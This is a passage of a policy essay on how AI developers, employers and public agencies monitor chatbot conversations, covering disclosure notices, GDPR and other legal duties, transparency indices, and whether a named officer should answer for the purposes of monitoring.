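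US law does less than European law to stop employers from using what they find through monitoring to appraise workers. Fortune lists New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine among the states that require employers to tell workers about monitoring. Maine also bans visual monitoring in workers' homes and personal vehicles. But a duty to give notice doesn't prevent employers from using the results for appraisals if the notice is broad enough.

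### Public agencies

People can't choose another tax office the way they can sometimes leave an employer. Suppose a benefits agency runs a chatbot, and a claimant asks whether occasional babysitting counts as income. The agency keeps the conversation to check whether the chatbot answered correctly. Its fraud team then requests a list of everyone who has asked about undeclared work. Some of them may be cheating, but many were trying to follow the rules. People who hear about the list will stop asking and make more mistakes on their forms.

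In the United States, the main rule on federal agencies' monitoring of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use and monitor them afterward, with periodic human review where feasible. They should look for falling performance, security problems, changes in how people use the system, and harm to privacy or civil rights. OMB gave agencies a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any system that did not, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

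These are sensible things to monitor, and all of them concern the AI. OMB left secondary uses of the records mostly to older law, especially the Privacy Act of 1974. Under that Act, an agency can disclose records to outsiders for a published "routine use" that is compatible with the reason it collected them. Agency staff may also use records they need for their duties. The fraud team could argue that it needs the list, and the claimant would have little basis for objecting. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and only in records the agency looks up by name or another identifier.

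Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly requires departments to monitor the outcomes of their systems on a schedule, to catch unintended results and check that the systems comply with the law. Since 2023 the directive has also covered decisions about the government's own employees. The Privacy Act separately limits a department's use of information to the purpose for which the department obtained it, or a use "consistent with that purpose". This gives the babysitter a better argument than US law does, because investigating people for what they asked is not obviously consistent with helping them fill in a form.

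### How widely an employer should use its logs

Employers have good reasons to want more from their logs than a list of passwords. An employee who plans to join a competitor might have the chatbot summarise the client list a few names at a time over three weeks, and nobody would notice this from a single prompt. If a loan officer uses the chatbot to draft refusals that turn out to be discriminatory, the bank is responsible for them, and the log may be the only record of what happened. The log could also clear the loan officer if the chatbot introduced the discrimination. A law firm has to know whether a lawyer pasted a client's file into the wrong system, because it may have to tell the client.

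Leaks seem to be common. In a survey reported by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, 23% of workers said they had pasted internal emails, memos or documents into a personal AI account, and 11.8% said they had entered customer or client information. An employer also can't predict which prompt an investigation will need. A bank would be embarrassed if it found a thief but couldn't use its own logs as evidence.

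These cases justify keeping logs and opening some of them, but they don't justify letting line managers browse the logs to assess employees' skills. Investigations of the discriminatory letters and the misplaced client file both start from a known event, so the employer can open one person's log for particular dates, with approval from someone outside that person's team. Catching the employee who is copying the client list requires continuous scanning, but software can scan for a short, published list of harms and pass on only the matches.

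Workers might accept monitoring for a single, stated purpose that benefits them. In a 2024 survey by the research firm Qualtrics, 43% of respondents said they would probably or definitely share their work messages to help their employer find and fix problems with employees' experience at work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). That is a high figure for something so intrusive, but the question specified one purpose, helping the staff, and described sharing as voluntary. Monitoring at work is seldom voluntary, and an employee who asks the company's chatbot about joining a union has particular reason to worry about who reads the log.

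Using the logs widely could also make the employer less secure. Fortune (2025) reported that MIT's Project NANDA found only 40% of companies had bought official AI subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The monitoring firm Cyberhaven, cited by KRDO, reported that most chatbot use at work is through accounts employers can't see. An employee who learns that managers read the company chatbot's logs can switch to another chatbot on a personal phone, where the bank's scanner won't find the password.

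## What should be disclosed about monitoring, and to whom

An employee might switch to a personal phone because managers might read the company's logs, and a chatbot user might wonder whether anyone at the developer will see a question about a lump. With a monitoring notice, neither should have to guess. Hardly anyone thinks developers and employers should publish nothing, so the disagreement is about what the notice should contain. Secrecy makes good sense for some of the possible contents and very little for others, so it helps to consider each separately.

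### Eight things to disclose or withhold

| What a developer could disclose | Best case for openness | Best case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| That monitoring happens | People can decide what to type | Offenders who don't know about it are easier to catch |
| Its purposes | Outsiders can tell when the developer goes beyond them | Offenders could infer which harms nobody is looking for |
| The data and how long they last | People can judge what a leak or a court order would expose | Patient attackers could plan around it |
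| Who reads the text | People may write differently for software than for a contractor | Reviewers could face harassment |
| What can follow from a flag | People can object before it happens to them | A published list could tie the developer's hands in an unusual case |
| Error rates | Nobody can otherwise tell how many innocent people monitoring affects | Plaintiffs could use them in court, and a breakdown would show which detector is weakest |
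| Exact thresholds | Users could check that everyone gets the same treatment | Offenders could try to stay just below them |
| Individual decisions | A person can't contest a decision they don't know about | Telling a suspect could ruin an investigation |

The case for secrecy is weakest in the first five rows. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 127 distinct prohibited uses in the public policies of 30 developers. A developer that already forbids malware reveals very little by adding that it looks for malware. Reviewers' names can stay private, but users would want to know whether reviewers are employees or contractors, as the reaction to OpenAI's Project Lily showed.

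"Threshold" can mean either the score at which software flags a conversation or a written standard, such as OpenAI's test for when to call the police. Keeping the score secret is reasonable, because it changes often and means little to an outsider. Determined attackers can learn something about it by trial and error, but publishing it would also help the much larger number of casual offenders. It's hard to see how knowing a written standard would help a would-be attacker, and OpenAI's account of how it loosened its test let other people debate whether the old one had been right.

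Trade secrets are a more general objection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 questions, that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing for example that figures on computing power could help a competitor work out how Google builds its models. A misuse classifier deserves some of the same protection because it's expensive to build and a rival could copy the design, but a retention period doesn't. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, describe how they protect their models from theft, so they evidently think a general account of a security measure can be safe to publish.

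Legal exposure is the objection I would expect a company's lawyers to press hardest.

Suppose a developer checks 400 threats that its reviewers dismissed and finds that 12 were serious. If it publishes that figure, future plaintiffs can use it as evidence against the developer, while a rival that never checked has no such figure to disclose. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts developers that look for their own mistakes at a disadvantage. Requiring every developer to make and publish the same measurements would remove most of that disadvantage.

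Developers sometimes publish error rates. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* includes one for a monitor that looks for dangerous biology requests to OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI found that the monitor missed four dangerous conversations in a test and calculated that it caught 98.7%, which implies that the test included about 300. That is a good result, but a biology student would also want to know how many harmless conversations the monitor flags.

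### What developers disclose now

For the index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the results. The scoring is fairly strict. For example, OpenAI named the outside organisations that tested o3 before release but got no point because it left out the terms of the tests and any payments.

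Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged, so some of the fall reflects a harder test. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%.

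Three groups of questions come closest to monitoring:

| Share of points | Average of 13 | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-deployment monitoring | 43% | 57% | 43% | 29% | 71% |
| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The seven questions in the first row cover matters such as rewards for finding faults, reports of security and misuse incidents, and ways for users to send feedback. None is about whether staff read prompts, so OpenAI's 71% is weak evidence of how well it explains that to users.

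The third row is more relevant, but two of its five questions inflate the scores. Those two cover who may use the model and for what, and every company got both points. The other three cover how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and how the rules vary between regions. Companies averaged just under half the points on those three, and Meta got none.

OpenAI had also begun to disclose less about enforcement. In 2024 it cited the document it published with GPT-4, which described its classifiers, reviewers, warnings and bans. The equivalent document for o3 covered little beyond the model's ability to refuse some image requests. OpenAI has since published a much fuller account of how it handles violent users, so the index may reflect a low point in its disclosure.

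Klyman found that, of the 14 developers that submitted reports for the 2024 index, ten gave some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal enforcement decisions, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for them. Google reported that it had taken no action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Klyman suspects that some companies publish such policies partly for public relations, since an unenforced policy costs them nothing.

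A standard form helps only if it requires enough detail. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposed a template with an entry for "monitoring mechanism". In the sample entry, the AI company Inflection explains that it automates monitoring to understand usage, the quality of conversations and where its models might break its safety policy. That completes the entry, but a user still wouldn't know whether a person reads the conversations or how long Inflection keeps them. The entry also groups product improvement and safety together instead of disclosing them as separate purposes.

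*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether companies disclose the changes they make to AI systems after release. On its 29-question scorecard, nine developers averaged 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI earned the most points, 23 out of 37, although Cohere earned a slightly higher share of the points available to it. Meta came last with eight. One person scored the developers, and a second checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

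This scorecard shows how hard it would be to notice a change in the monitoring of users, though it doesn't measure that monitoring either. Eight of the nine developers keep public release notes, but only two use them to point out changes that affect safety. None ties its content policy to a particular version of a model. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update, and want developers to log such changes publicly within a fixed period.

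### Three notices side by side

Neither instrument covers who reads prompts, so the notices themselves are a better guide. The table compares Microsoft's documentation for businesses that use OpenAI's models through Azure with OpenAI's US privacy policy of September 2026, Anthropic's page on consumer data, and what those two companies publish elsewhere.

| | OpenAI, consumers | Anthropic, consumers | Microsoft, businesses |
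|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preventing fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and protecting its services | Finding and acting on breaches of its usage policy | Detecting harmful content and abuse |
| Who or what reads the text | "Any Content" is open to monitoring. A separate page explains that trained staff review flagged chats | The retention page mentions only automated systems | Software, then another AI model, then an employee if the automated check is unavailable or unsure |
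| Ordinary text | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it | Not stored when the AI model checks it |
| Flagged text | Longer, with no period given | Up to two years, and scores for up to seven | In a separate store for each customer |
| Possible consequences | A ban, or disclosure to the authorities and others | A ban | An email, then suspension or termination |
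| Chance to object | Appeal against a ban | Appeal against a ban | Usually a chance to explain or fix the problem |

Microsoft explains most clearly when a person reads the text, perhaps because its customers' lawyers ask about it. None of the three notices gives the share of flags that are wrong.

OpenAI's policy seems to be missing a number or a few words where a reader would expect the retention period for banned content. It reads "we may retain that data for to protect our services". OpenAI also reserves the right to share personal data with the authorities, "industry peers" and others if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms. This might surprise a user who expected only to have their account closed. The policy is more helpful to employees, because it discloses that the administrators of a business account may be able to read what they type.

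Anthropic's page gives specific retention periods, which is an advantage. But it also lets the company keep any chat "as necessary to combat violations" of its usage policy, so two years isn't a firm limit. If Anthropic still had a flagged chat after three years, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had broken its commitment.

A notice can describe monitoring plainly enough for people to understand it and act on it, even if they don't like it. In 2025 Google asked Gemini users, in its privacy notice, not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It also told them that it could keep chats read by reviewers for up to three years, even if users deleted their activity.

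### What the law requires developers to disclose

When an organisation collects data directly from someone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to explain its purposes and legal ground, who will receive the data, how long it will keep it or how it decides, and how to complain. It must also give contact details for its data protection officer, if it has one. If it later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell people first. OpenAI last updated its separate *Europe privacy policy* (2026) on 24 August, about two weeks before the US one.

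Article 14 of the GDPR covers people whose data came from someone else. If a user describes a sister's drinking, the developer holds health data about someone who may never have opened an account. The developer would normally have to inform her within a month, but it has no practical way to reach her. The GDPR makes an exception where informing someone would take disproportionate effort, provided the organisation protects that person's interests in other ways, including by making the information public. A public notice may therefore be the only notice available to the sister.

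People have stronger rights when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If a company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh the claim. A developer can avoid these rules if an employee genuinely makes the decision to close an account.

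Two other laws require disclosure mainly to governments. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the national regulator about any serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. The provider usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Like Article 72, this duty will have little practical effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

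California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, but the office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Neither law would require a developer to report wrongful bans, even if they affected a thousand people.

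SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule on redactions would suit monitoring notices. If a developer disclosed that it had withheld its flagging score to prevent evasion, readers would know what was missing and a regulator could ask for it later.

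### What social media reports have achieved

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest precedent. It requires online platforms to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Platforms must usually give a user reasons for removing a post or suspending an account, and explain how to challenge the decision. They must also send those reasons, without personal data, to a public database.

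The results have been mixed. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Many entries were inconsistent, X's most of all, and the form let platforms be vague about important points. Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million entries from one month and found that platforms overwhelmingly relied on their own terms rather than on the law. An AI developer's report would probably also rely mostly on the developer's own rules, so its figures would depend heavily on how the developer had written them.

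Reports under an earlier German law show how misleading a count can be. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about 1,704 items, while YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000. Facebook's count was lower because its complaint form was hard to find and it left out complaints that people made by other routes. Germany fined it €2 million in 2019. OpenAI's count of police referrals would need clear definitions to avoid being similarly misleading.

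Still, X's reports did lead to action. They showed that it had cut its content moderators by almost 20% between late 2023 and spring 2024, and had reduced the EU languages they covered from 11 to seven. In May 2024 the European Commission demanded an explanation. The disclosure worked because X had to report the same figures twice, so anyone could compare them. A developer that regularly published how many people read prompts, and how many conversations they opened, would allow the same comparison.

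### Who needs to know what

If a developer closes a crime novelist's account, she needs to know which conversation led to the closure, which rule that conversation broke, whether a person read it, and how to appeal. Publishing those details would embarrass her without helping the public. The public needs the notice and the total number of accounts closed for each type of harm, people who appealed, and appeals that succeeded.

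The developer can delay the explanation if giving it immediately would put someone in danger. But the developer could easily apply this exception to everyone, so someone outside the investigation should have to approve each delay and renew it every few months.

An auditor can see material withheld from the public, including the score at which a conversation is flagged and a sample of flagged conversations. The auditor could check whether reviewers treat similar cases alike, then publish the error rate without the details behind it. This is a good compromise on disclosing thresholds, but it depends on the auditor's independence. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms choose and pay their own auditors. A regulator has less reason to please the company and can demand documents, though it may not have enough staff to read them. The regulator should receive everything the developer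 removed from the public version.

An employer should show staff the purpose and access rules before anyone else, because staff face the consequences. A works council or union could act as the auditor if it has someone with the technical knowledge.

### A specimen notice

A short notice should be specific enough for an outsider to catch the developer breaking it, without helping anyone avoid detection. A user should also come away knowing who might read their words and what could happen next. This one is for a consumer chatbot, and its figures are invented:

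> Software checks every conversation for attempts to get help with fraud, hacking or violence. If it flags yours, our staff may read it. We don't use these checks for advertising or training chatbots. We keep copies for 30 days, or one year if staff confirm a flag, unless a court orders us to keep them longer. We may warn you or close your account. We call the police only if a reviewer believes someone's life is in danger. We will tell you what we decided and why, but may delay this if someone is at risk. You can appeal to a different reviewer. Last year, 62% of the flags we reviewed were correct. The linked page lists more figures, past versions of this notice and your rights. We last updated this notice on 1 December 2026.

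The linked page would have to give the rest of the information Article 13 requires, such as the legal basis, and explain what happens to information about people who don't use the chatbot. It could also name who is responsible for the monitoring. "Violence" is still a broad word, so a few examples would help a war historian tell whether it covers their work.

A company's lawyers would object most to disclosing the 62% figure. It would also be the most informative part of the disclosure, because users would learn that more than a third of the flags staff read are mistakes. The developer would need to explain how it decides that a flag was correct, because otherwise it could improve the figure by changing the definition.

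### When hardly anyone reads the notice

Most users will not read even a 120-word notice. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped its privacy policy. The network's terms allowed it to share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child. About 98% of the students missed these clauses. It would be unreasonable to treat users who haven't read a monitoring notice as having agreed to everything in it.

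A notice can still matter if only a few people read it carefully. Journalists report the parts that would surprise their readers. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*, for example, reported that a chat suggesting danger to others could reach a human reviewer and then the police. Corporate customers' lawyers can ask for better terms. A regulator can hold the company to what it wrote, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Gateway Learning, even if no customer has read it.

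AI can also do some of the reading. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for the same information about six companies as their own team. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 questions, and missed information they had found on eight. Experts still had to remove irrelevant results. The agent used a model from 2025. Current models are much more capable, so a newspaper or consumer group could now compare dozens of notices every week at little cost.

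Readers can't tell from a notice alone whether it's true. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could look for unflagged conversations more than 30 days old, or check the access log for anyone on the advertising team. Journalists have to rely on leaks, as 404 Media did for Project Lily, or test the product themselves. A researcher who deliberately triggers a safety system may lose their account. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which fully exempted researchers from its usage rules. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they scored had terms that could restrict outside benchmarking, and they propose legal protection for people who do it in the public interest. That protection would also need to cover people who test monitoring, for example by submitting a hundred harmless fictional murder scenes to see how many lead to an account closure.

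## Whether to name a person responsible for monitoring

A developer could end its monitoring notice with the name of the person responsible for the monitoring, as HEW wanted in 1973. This would help people with complaints. A crime novelist whose appeal has failed may have only a support address left to try, where a different employee might answer each message. If the notice names an officer, she can write to that person, who can't say that another department is responsible.

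Naming a person is also supposed to prevent responsibility from being spread across so many people that nobody takes it. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it. Managers who work together are not much like strangers on an intercom, but several ministers in Singapore repeated the same wrong promise about contact tracing data for months, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking it.

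The officer's job could also include refusing requests for monitoring data. An engineer might think it wrong to give the advertising team a month of prompts, but refusing a vice-president's request isn't part of an engineer's job.

The main worry about naming someone is that the company will blame that person for decisions other people made. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony after hackers stole data on about 57 million people. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time. Sullivan had helped to hide the theft, so he was not simply a scapegoat, but a careful person might still hesitate to accept a similar post.

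An officer's review can also become a formality, with the officer signing an assessment that the team wanting the data has already written. Most officers are paid by the organisation they check, which may respond to too many refusals by reorganising their department.

### Five kinds of officer

The GDPR's data protection officer is the model that most directly concerns personal data. An organisation must appoint one if it is a public body, or if its core activities involve large-scale, regular monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. A big chatbot developer almost certainly has to appoint one. The organisation must publish the officer's contact details, but not necessarily their name.

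Two other EU models come from medicine. Article 104 of the EU's medicines directive requires a drug company to have a qualified person responsible for drug safety monitoring. That person must live and work in the EU, and the company must give their name to regulators. Article 15 of the medical devices regulation requires device makers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who needs either a relevant degree and a year's experience or four years' experience.

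The UK created its senior managers regime after the 2008 financial crisis and the Libor scandal, in which traders manipulated an interest rate and their superiors were hard to hold responsible. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows whom to ask when something goes wrong. In the US, the 2025 White House memorandum that sets federal agencies' monitoring duties also requires them to have a chief AI officer.

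| Officer | Duties and powers | Independence | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer (GDPR, Articles 37 to 39) | Advises the organisation, checks that it follows the law, and deals with the regulator and people's questions. Has no veto | Takes no instructions on how to do the job, reports to top management, and can't be dismissed or penalised for doing it | None under the GDPR, which holds the organisation liable |
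| Qualified person for drug safety | Sets up and maintains the system for detecting side effects, with enough authority to improve it | No special protection against dismissal in EU law | Depends on the country, though the company stays responsible |
| Person responsible for regulatory compliance | Ensures that the maker checks devices before release, keeps its documents current, and follows up and reports problems | Must suffer no disadvantage for doing the job properly | Depends on the country |
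| UK senior manager | Runs a defined part of the firm | Belongs to management, but usually needs the regulator's approval before starting | A fine or a ban, if the firm breaks the rules in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |
| US chief AI officer | Oversees the agency's use of AI, and can grant or withdraw waivers from the minimum safeguards | Answers to the agency's leadership | None in the memorandum |

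Most of these officers exist to make sure monitoring happens and works. A drug safety officer gets into trouble for missing a side effect, and has little reason to object if the company collects too much. The US chief AI officer has a more obvious conflict, because the memorandum gives the same person the job of promoting AI and the power to waive its safeguards.

The data protection officer is the only one of the five whose job clearly includes asking what data is for, but that officer can only advise. In February 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if another of their roles involves deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data. An organisation that wants someone to answer for the purpose of its monitoring therefore has to choose someone else and let the data protection officer check that person's decisions.

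British hospitals have had an officer of roughly this kind since the late 1990s. The *Caldicott Guardian* is a senior member of staff who protects patients' confidentiality, and the first principle they apply is that the organisation must justify every purpose for using patients' information. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had a Guardian when it gave Google DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. In 2017 the ICO found that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because patients would not have expected that use. The app was for patients' benefit and the testing was for safety, and an officer is most likely to let through requests that sound reasonable in this way.

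### What happened at the banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks and insurers, evaluated the senior managers regime in 2020. It surveyed firms, interviewed people who worked under the regime and asked its own supervisors. About 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator about a rule it had introduced. The study also had no comparison group, because every bank had come under the regime on the same day. Banks had adapted to several other reforms since the financial crisis, which could also have affected behaviour.

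The fines show more clearly what the regime expects from managers. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking it properly. A developer that accepts a contractor's word about how it handles prompts could make the same mistake. The case shows that the regulator can hold an individual manager responsible for a failure, although the fine came five years later and was small enough for a senior banker to afford.

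Jes Staley's conduct as chief executive of Barclays is a closer parallel to purpose drift. In 2016 he asked the bank's security team to find out who had written anonymous letters criticising a colleague he had hired. Compliance staff told him this was inappropriate, and the search stopped. A few weeks later he came to believe, wrongly, that he had clearance and asked again, and the team sought help from a US law enforcement agency. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018.

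Since that March, UK law had required banks to appoint a whistleblowers' champion, whose job was to protect people like the letter writer. The advice Staley received stopped him only until he asked again. If the security team had needed a second signature to start a search, his mistake would have mattered much less.

Better evidence that personal liability changes behaviour comes from nineteenth-century New England. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared bankers who married before and after a change in marriage law. The earlier group could lose their wives' property if they went bankrupt, while the later group's wives kept theirs. Banks run by the later group borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The bankers probably didn't time their weddings with liability in mind, so the comparison is fairly convincing.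 But losing the family's money is a much stronger threat than a fine of £81,620, and a banker would eventually have to face his bad loans, whereas a developer's misuse of prompts may never be discovered.

### What happened to data protection officers

In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities examined the position of data protection officers and received more than 17,000 replies, mostly to questionnaires. Most of the officers were fairly positive, saying they had the skills they needed and received no instructions about how to do their job. But in its January 2024 report on the results, the European Data Protection Board said that some officers had too little time or money, some held other posts that conflicted with the role, and some did not report regularly to top management. A few organisations that needed an officer had none.

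Two enforcement cases show how companies can undermine the role by giving the officer conflicting duties. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit. In 2022 Berlin's authority announced a fine of €525,000 against part of an online retail group. Its officer was also the managing director of two companies that processed the retailer's data, so he was checking his own decisions. Neither authority needed to show that the conflict had led to misuse of anyone's data.

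noyb asked more than 1,000 data protection professionals in Europe a blunter question. About 74% thought that an authority that walked into an average company would find relevant violations. noyb campaigns for stricter enforcement, and people who share its views may have been likelier to answer. But many of the respondents were data protection officers themselves, describing the sort of company in which they work. Having an officer evidently doesn't guarantee compliance, although things might be worse without one.

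We can't tell from this evidence how much worse. The law requires an officer at nearly every large organisation that handles sensitive data, so there are few similar organisations without one to compare. Organisations that voluntarily appoint a good officer probably already care more about privacy. Most importantly, people outside the organisation can't see an officer's main achievement. If an officer informally persuades the advertising team to drop a request, no regulator counts it, but any refusal that management ignored can appear in an enforcement case.

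### What the EU's Code asks of AI developers

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. A large developer counts as complying if it gives out four responsibilities:

- *Oversight* goes to a committee of the board, or to another suitable independent body.
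- *Ownership* goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research.
- *Support and monitoring* goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run those activities.
- *Assurance*, which means checking that everything works and telling the board, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit.

Here "monitoring" means watching how the company manages risk, not reading users' prompts. Separating the second and third roles is sensible because the executive who wants to release a model is then not the only one who judges whether the release is safe. Signatories must also ensure that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy attitude to risk. The Code's examples include not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities.

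The Code requires developers to assign roles but not to publish anyone's name. It also does not create the personal liability that worries UK senior managers. Similarly, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require providers to have an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff, but providers will not have to name an officer.

### Who answers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

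OpenAI (2026) published a framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the Code and California's SB 53. It still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has separate documents, with a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy, while Google has kept to one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
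|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for carrying out the framework | One company for the US and another for the EU | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Roles across the organisation |
| Who decides whether a risk is acceptable | The chief executive or a person they designate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
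| Who oversees them | The board of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A council that includes senior managers and Alphabet directors |
| Outside checks | May consult external experts | A yearly review of whether it followed its procedures, and outside review of some risk reports | May involve outside parties |

The section on responsibility in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Ireland, but no individual. The company's executive leadership and six other roles or groups, including the heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems and the general counsel, may propose changes to the framework. The legal department runs the process. Important changes go "for oversight" to the board of OpenAI Ireland and to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI publishes them with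 reasons within 30 days. This provides a useful record of changes to the framework, but it does not show a regulator which department to contact to find out who approved a new use of prompts.

Anthropic comes closest to having a responsible officer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for implementing the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can complain anonymously to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. These are good protections against officers investigating themselves.

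The policy describes the post but doesn't say who holds it. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in 2024. A chief science officer knows the models well and can get a meeting with anyone. But the Code treats research as a source of systemic risk, so a person who ran it could be an "owner" but not the separate executive who checks the owners.

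In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, an unnamed governance function decides whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research group GovAI, criticises the new governance section for not explaining who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. Google (2026) gives a little more detail elsewhere. A forum called Launch Review approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

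Google is also the company that names people on a governance page. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* identifies Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs of the council that reviews its research and projects. Someone with a complaint about a Gemini conversation would at least know two names, although neither woman has publicly taken responsibility for how Google uses what people type.

### Effectiveness has an owner, purpose does not

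OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat monitoring as a safeguard. OpenAI lists classifiers, human review and investigations among the ways it finds out whether a model needs further protection. If those tools missed a group building a biological weapon, OpenAI's framework would at least lead to an investigation. But the marketing department would not breach the framework by using the prompts collected for monitoring. The framework also describes a security and privacy programme that protects customers' data against *unauthorised* access, but this does not cover a new use that management has approved.

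Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. Anthropic promises to maintain the safeguards described in its risk reports, or to track and report notable changes. If it started scanning half as many prompts, it would probably have to report the change. But using the scanned prompts for an additional purpose would not increase the risk of a catastrophe, so the Responsible Scaling Officer would have no clear duty to report it, let alone prevent it.

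Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Two months later it introduced the 30-day rule for business customers. It's proper for a safety team to ask what it could catch by keeping data longer, but the officer's listed duties don't include asking what else someone might do with the data Anthropic keeps. The promise not to use the data for anything unrelated to safety then disappeared from the help page, and a customer who noticed would not have known whom to ask.

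The data protection officer is the obvious person to ask about European users' data. But the GDPR gives that officer no authority over a US customer's prompts, and even in Europe the company doesn't have to follow the officer's advice.

### An officer, a committee or an auditor

Project Lily, in which contractors graded ChatGPT's answers for tone and emojis, is a useful test of the alternatives. Suppose someone at a developer proposes a similar programme using conversations the company already stores.

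A committee would probably review the proposal best. It could include a lawyer, an engineer who knows whether removing names works, and someone from the team that handles users' complaints. Seven people would also be harder to pressure than one. But a committee can easily approve something when each member assumes that another has checked the awkward part. When OpenAI's investigators and lawyers disagreed about which users to report to the police, the outcome depended on who had the final say, and outsiders still can't tell who is accountable for it.

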